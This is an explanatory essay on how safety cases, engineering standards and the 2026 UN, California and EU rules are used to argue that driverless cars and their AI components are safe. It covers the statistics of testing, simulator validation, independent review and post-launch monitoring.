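A developer may have results from road driving, simulated tests, proofs about parts of a network and a monitor that can override the network. Each covers part of the risk, and the developer uses a safety case to argue that together they cover enough of it. British regulators have required safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms for decades, and California and the United Nations have now written them into rules for driverless cars.

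### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case makes a claim, such as "the car stays out of closed lanes", and supports it with evidence that a reviewer can check, such as a log of test runs. It also includes an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. A log of 500 successful tests is weak evidence without an argument that the lane closures in the tests resemble those the car will meet.

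The claim also needs limits and a number. Suppose a company claims that, on one state's freeways, its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closed lanes they approach. Its engineers divide this into narrower claims that they can support directly:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The training and test data cover the closures that cars will meet | Counts of images by type of closure, lighting and weather | The list of types may leave one out, such as a police traffic break |
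| The simulator reproduces the car's real failures | Closures staged on a test track and repeated in simulation | Staged closures may be tidier than real ones |
| The cars avoid closed lanes in service | 3,000 approaches without an entry | Many approaches may be to the same few closures |
| The company would notice an entry and act on it | Alerts from the cars and drills with remote staff | A car that doesn't recognise a closure can't report that it has entered one |

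By the rule of three, 3,000 approaches to closed lanes without an entry would give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided each approach is an independent trial. Engineers can't assume that, because seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on a single day in May 2026. If the cars made the 3,000 approaches at only 100 closures, and every car runs the same software and reacts to a given closure in the same way, the company has only 100 independent results. With the same confidence, those results show only that the cars enter fewer than 3% of closures.

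The sub-claims can also share a weakness. If the company has few photographs of closures at night, it may use a simulator to render images for training, and the claim about data coverage then depends on the simulator. If the test images come from the same simulator, a mistake in how it draws reflective cones undermines both the training data and the test results, although the table lists them as separate support.

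Even without a shared weakness, doubts about the sub-claims can add up. If all four have to be true and the company is 95% confident in each, its confidence in the whole could be as low as 80%, because the four 5% doubts could apply in different circumstances.

To monitor the cars, the company could compare their recorded positions with the road agency's list of closures. This would show when a car had entered a closed road, even if the car hadn't detected the closure, but it would miss emergency closures that the agency hadn't yet listed.

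If a self-driving car's outputs are opaque, engineers who have tested it with traffic cones can't assume that the results also hold for barrels. They could support that inference in the safety case with a post-hoc explanation, but they would then need another sub-claim, with its own evidence, that the explanation is faithful.

### What the engineering standards cover

Several documents help engineers decide what belongs in such an argument. AMLAS, a free guide that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, covers the part about a machine-learning model. In its data stage, developers write requirements for how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, then record how they met them. They also keep the verification data away from the people who build the model, so that the builders can't adjust it until it passes one particular set of tests. This separation doesn't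 reveal a generator's omissions if the same generator produced both the development data and the verification data.

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A camera can work as designed and still fail to show a pedestrian clearly enough for the software to recognise them. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures and sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Reflective strips on clothing probably began as an unknown hazard for the cars that hit the IIHS mannequin, but engineers could work on it once testers had found it. It is harder to argue that the hazards nobody has found are rare enough, and a hand-built simulator helps little with this because it mostly contains what its builders thought to include.

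ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to AI components in road vehicles. It defines a dataset lifecycle that runs from initial requirements through collection and labelling to maintenance. A team that adds rendered scenes of construction zones in its third year would therefore have to revisit the claims it made about the data in its first year.

UL 4600, which the American standards company UL first published in 2020, covers the whole driverless vehicle. Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised Waymo's quick fixes, was its principal author. The standard lists subjects a safety case has to address, requires independent assessment, and connects the claims to measurements the developer takes after launch. It doesn't set a minimum mileage or a driving test.

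The ISO/IEC 5259 series defines measures of data quality for machine learning, including completeness and representativeness. A developer can easily count the images that show cones and those that show barrels, but needs a survey of real closures to know whether the proportion is right. ISO's overview of synthetic data doesn't set a passing threshold for generated images either, because it is a technical report, which contains information but no requirements.

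None of these documents requires a readable explanation of every output for a system to count as safe. A company can write a complete safety case for an opaque model if the other evidence is strong enough.

### How regulators assess a simulator

In June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must run an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life, and that their test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. The rules apply to driverless cars and to systems that let the driver stop watching the road in some situations, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

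Manufacturers have to combine virtual, track and road tests and document a safety case, according to *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. According to the same source, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Developers can train for a fixed test. A safety case avoids this problem, but an assessor then has to judge the quality of an argument.

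*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, bases a simulator's credibility on five properties. Capability is what the simulator can represent, such as a cone lying on its side. Accuracy is how closely its results match measurements, and correctness is whether its code and data are sound. Usability covers the training and experience of the people who run it. The fifth property is fitness for purpose, which the manufacturer has to demonstrate, so a simulator that is acceptable for testing motorway driving might not be acceptable for city streets.

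The manufacturer demonstrates the simulator's accuracy by comparing simulated and real results, but a poorly chosen measure can make a bad simulator look good. Suppose a company stages 200 lane closures on a track and repeats each one in simulation. The real car enters the closed lane in 12 of them, while the simulated car enters it in 2 of those 12 and no others. The results agree in 190 of the 200 cases, or 95%, even though the simulator missed 10 of the 12 real failures. A simulator in which the car never entered a closed lane would still have agreed in 94% of cases. An assessor should therefore ask how many real failures the simulator reproduced, as well as how often it agreed overall.

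According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal of 10 June 2026 would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, the set of programs that together produce the simulated test. An assessor could then compare those limitations with the safety case. If a manufacturer reports that its lidar model leaves out spray from wet roads, for example, simulated results can't support a claim about driving in heavy rain. The documentation will still include only limitations that the manufacturer has noticed.

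The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers selling cars in the United States, supported ratifying the global rules but objected to much of their detail. It called the simulator requirements "extremely prescriptive" because they cover the qualifications of individual staff, and said regulators should instead judge what a simulator produces. The objection has some merit, since qualified staff can still produce an unrealistic simulation. But an assessor can compare only a small share of simulated runs with real ones, so the competence of the people who set up the simulator matters for the rest.

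The Alliance's stronger objection is that the draft sets no benchmark for sufficient validation. Manufacturers must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the draft doesn't specify how many scenarios are enough. The comparison with a "competent and careful human driver" has the same problem, because there is no agreed way to measure such a driver. As a result, two honest assessors could reach opposite decisions on the same safety case.

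Authorities may also run their own confirmatory tests. Proposed guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would let an assessor choose scenarios inside the operational design domain, at its edge or beyond it, and run them virtually if they are within the toolchain's scope. A virtual check on the manufacturer's own simulator would miss any fault that the simulator fails to reproduce. Track tests avoid this problem, but there will be few of them. If a car enters 1 in every 100 closures, 20 randomly chosen tests have an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong. An assessor who uses the safety case to pick the weakest point will be more likely to find a fault than one who tests at random.

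End-to-end driving systems, which rely on a single AI model, may eventually get their own requirements. In October 2026, Japan proposed discussing them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan was concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a model decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators would struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan suggested that the drafting group first identify the issues, then consider specific requirements, and only then amend the rules.

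### When the UN rules take effect

WP.29's two sets of rules have similar content but different legal force. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. In November 2026 it was still legally a draft, although WP.29 had voted for it.

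The other text, Global Technical Regulation 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. The regulation doesn't bind manufacturers by itself. Each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, and a country that decides it can't adopt it must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). China told the drafting body in January that it was preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

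Adopting the rules would be awkward in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA does not approve them before sale. The Alliance argues that NHTSA lacks the legal authority for such approval and that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth expected under the rules. It would prefer that NHTSA require the documents through a separate regulation and audit them. It also wants NHTSA to be careful with some of the absolute wording, such as the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions".

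Another disputed provision says that after a collision, the car must stay where it is until a road safety agent directs it to move. This would have prevented Cruise's robotaxi from dragging a pedestrian while pulling over in 2023. The Alliance replies that in parts of the United States, an agent may not arrive for some time. A safety case would therefore have to cover a long wait in traffic as well as the risk of moving.

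NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance in the meantime. It opened a public docket on 31 July 2026 and plans to take comments for a year. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the proposed chapters include safety cases, work zones and advanced testing methods. Federal guidance may therefore cover work zones, the subject of Waymo's closed-lane recalls, before a federal rule does.

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules but warned against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology. The warning seems right, because the rules specify what manufacturers must argue, but nobody has yet seen how strictly authorities will judge those arguments.

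### California's rules for driverless fleets

California approved new autonomous vehicle regulations on 28 April 2026 without waiting for federal rules. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes them as the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. The regulations allow vehicles over 10,000 pounds, which California had previously excluded.

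A company tests first with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to deploy commercially. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that each phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Applicants must also submit a structured safety case that covers hardware, software and operational readiness.

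The mileage requirement can expose a badly flawed car but can't show that a car is safe. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury would show only that the injury rate is below 6,000 per 100 million miles, about 78 times the human rate of 77. For closed lanes, the number of encounters matters more than the distance. A car that met one every 500 miles would encounter 100 in 50,000 miles, and even if it entered none of them, its true rate of entering closed lanes could still be as high as 3%. Nearly all the support for any strong claim therefore has to come from the safety case.

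Police can now cite driverless cars for moving violations, and companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Local officials can also use electronic boundaries to keep the cars out of an area during an emergency. Koopman told the station that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, though he saw some merit in the argument that counting violations is enough. A public count would also provide evidence from outside the company about the claims in its safety case.

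Robotaxi companies must satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission as well as the Department of Motor Vehicles. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the new rules leave the commission's separate requirements unchanged. A permit also doesn't permanently settle whether a company's vehicles are safe. For example, the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November.

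### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is broader and regulates AI systems by their use. For uses it classes as high-risk, the developer's training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act doesn't forbid synthetic data, but a developer who relies on it would have to show that it represents the real people or conditions concerned, which again requires knowledge of them.

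The Act's transparency duty requires a system to be clear enough for the organisation using it to interpret its outputs and use them properly, but does not go as far as requiring faithful explanations. Under the human oversight duty, people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. A person who sees only a score of 0.83, with no reason for it, can stop the system but may have no basis for deciding when to do so.

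The 2026 Omnibus amended the Act so that the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Cars mostly fall outside these duties, because the EU approves them under its vehicle legislation. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

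The list of sensitive uses covers only some ad placement. It includes AI for recruitment and specifically mentions placing targeted job advertisements, so a system that decides who sees a lumber job could have to meet the data and oversight duties, but one that targets shoe advertisements would not. The list doesn't include brand-safety classifiers, although they can cost a publisher much of its income.

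### Published safety cases and outside reviews

Companies have published a good deal about how they build safety cases but much less of the evidence in them. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, released its framework in 2021. Its top claim is that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and five claims support it: that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. In April 2025, Aurora announced that it had completed the safety case for driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston. An outsider can judge whether the framework omits a subject, but can't check whether the test results show that the vehicles are proficient.

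In 2023, Waymo published a description of its own approach, including how it decides that a remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo's crash data let outsiders test some of the company's conclusions, but a crash rate can't replace the rest of the safety case. An outsider couldn't learn from it what evidence Waymo had in June 2026 that its cars would recognise construction zones after the recall.

An outside audit could fill that gap, depending on what the auditors examine. If they check only that the company has a procedure for reviewing simulated tests and that its staff follow it, a bad simulator could pass. To find the problem, they would have to rerun some tests or compare simulated closures with real ones. A press release about an audit may not make clear which kind of check was done.

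The driverless-car company Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its handling of an October 2023 collision, and the law firm brought in the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the technical cause. Cruise paid for the work and published the report in January 2024, with parts of the technical section blacked out. The report harshly criticised the company's leadership and its attitude to regulators. It shows that a paid reviewer can reach embarrassing conclusions, at least when regulators are already investigating and the company has lost its permits. A reviewer hired before launch works under different pressures, because an unfavourable result would delay the product and the public would never know what harm it had avoided.

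Payment is one of several threats to independence. The UN draft requires an independent review of the safety case, but the Alliance notes that the draft doesn't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications they need or who is liable if they approve a car that turns out to be dangerous. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation. They would have better access to the evidence than most outsiders, but could feel pressure to approve the car because their employer was waiting to launch it. Limited access is a problem for the company that reviews Meta's housing ads for the US government, since it has to work from totals that Meta supplies.

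### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. A team with 3,000 successful approaches to closures may include them all in its safety case without checking how many different closures they involved. Leveson would rather engineers start by trying to show that the system is unsafe.

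A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and left many hazards unresolved. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and they had treated the safety case as a formality. An outside company hired as the project's independent adviser failed to check the work properly. The accident is strong evidence that a safety case can be nearly worthless even when it is finished and an outside party has endorsed it.

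The Alliance also argues that detailed documents could freeze a design and slow improvements, because a company would have to revise them with every software update. That is a real burden for a fleet that updates monthly. But an update that changes how a car predicts traffic can also invalidate earlier evidence, as Waymo's August 2025 update did when its cars began passing school buses. A company that finds it too expensive to check which claims an update affects will have trouble knowing whether the new version is safe.

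Confidentiality is harder to resolve. A full safety case would reveal design choices, suppliers and known weaknesses. The Alliance fears that rivals could learn trade secrets and that American lawyers could use a company's internal safety analysis against it in court. It asks for confidentiality agreements, redacted public versions and limits on using such analyses as admissions. The fear of lawsuits can also affect safety, because engineers who expect a lawyer to read their doubts may stop writing them down. Redaction protects the company but may remove the comparison between simulator and road that an outsider would most want to see.

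### Looking for reasons why the case is wrong

One way to counter confirmation bias is to record doubts in the safety case itself. These doubts are called defeaters, and each gives a reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. For the lane claim, a reviewer might write, "At night, passing trucks knock cones over, and the test images show only upright cones." The team can respond by testing the car with fallen cones. If the car fails, they can fix the fault or narrow the claim to daytime driving. If nobody has run the test, the defeater stays open and the person who approves the launch can see it.

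This works best when the people looking for defeaters gain nothing from an early launch. They also need access to the evidence, because a reviewer who receives only the summary "the simulator achieved 95% agreement" cannot discover that it missed 10 of the 12 failures. Even a good reviewer will think of only some of the possible defeaters, so once the cars are on the road, the company also needs a way to learn that it was wrong.

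Safety performance indicators serve that purpose. Each one connects a claim to a measurement and a limit, and crossing the limit means the claim has to be re-examined, even if nobody has been hurt. Suppose a company claims that its cars enter at most 1 in 10,000 of the closed lanes they approach. If the fleet approaches 5,000 a month, the company should expect at most one entry every two months on average. If the claim were true and the entries were independent, the chance of three or more in one month would be at most about 1.4%. Three entries should therefore be enough for the company to stop relying on the claim, restrict freeway driving and find out which part of the argument failed. If all three happened at one closure, they would be weaker evidence against the claimed rate, but they would still show that the cars can't handle that closure.

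The choice of indicator determines which problems the company will notice. The European Commission tested two on recordings from SHRP2, a large American study of human drivers that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Both indicators are useful for rear-end crashes and similar conflicts, but a robotaxi alone in a closed lane may have nothing ahead of it for half a mile, and neither indicator would show a problem until it reached the workers.

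### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

The evidence that safety cases improve outcomes is thin. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms in 1992, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. The reforms also changed who inspected the platforms and how companies managed them, so a later fall in accidents couldn't be credited to safety cases alone.

A 2017 study for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill looked at whether safety cases work. They surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about the benefits that supporters claim. Practitioners can report whether writing a safety case helped them find a mistake or explain a design to a regulator, but they can't tell from their own projects how many accidents it prevented.

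A fair comparison would be especially difficult for driverless cars because few companies operate them, and those that write the most thorough safety cases may also have the most money, the best sensors and the most cautious managers. Waymo's safety case may have helped to lower its injury rate, but the low rate is just as compatible with good engineering that would have produced the same cars without a safety case.
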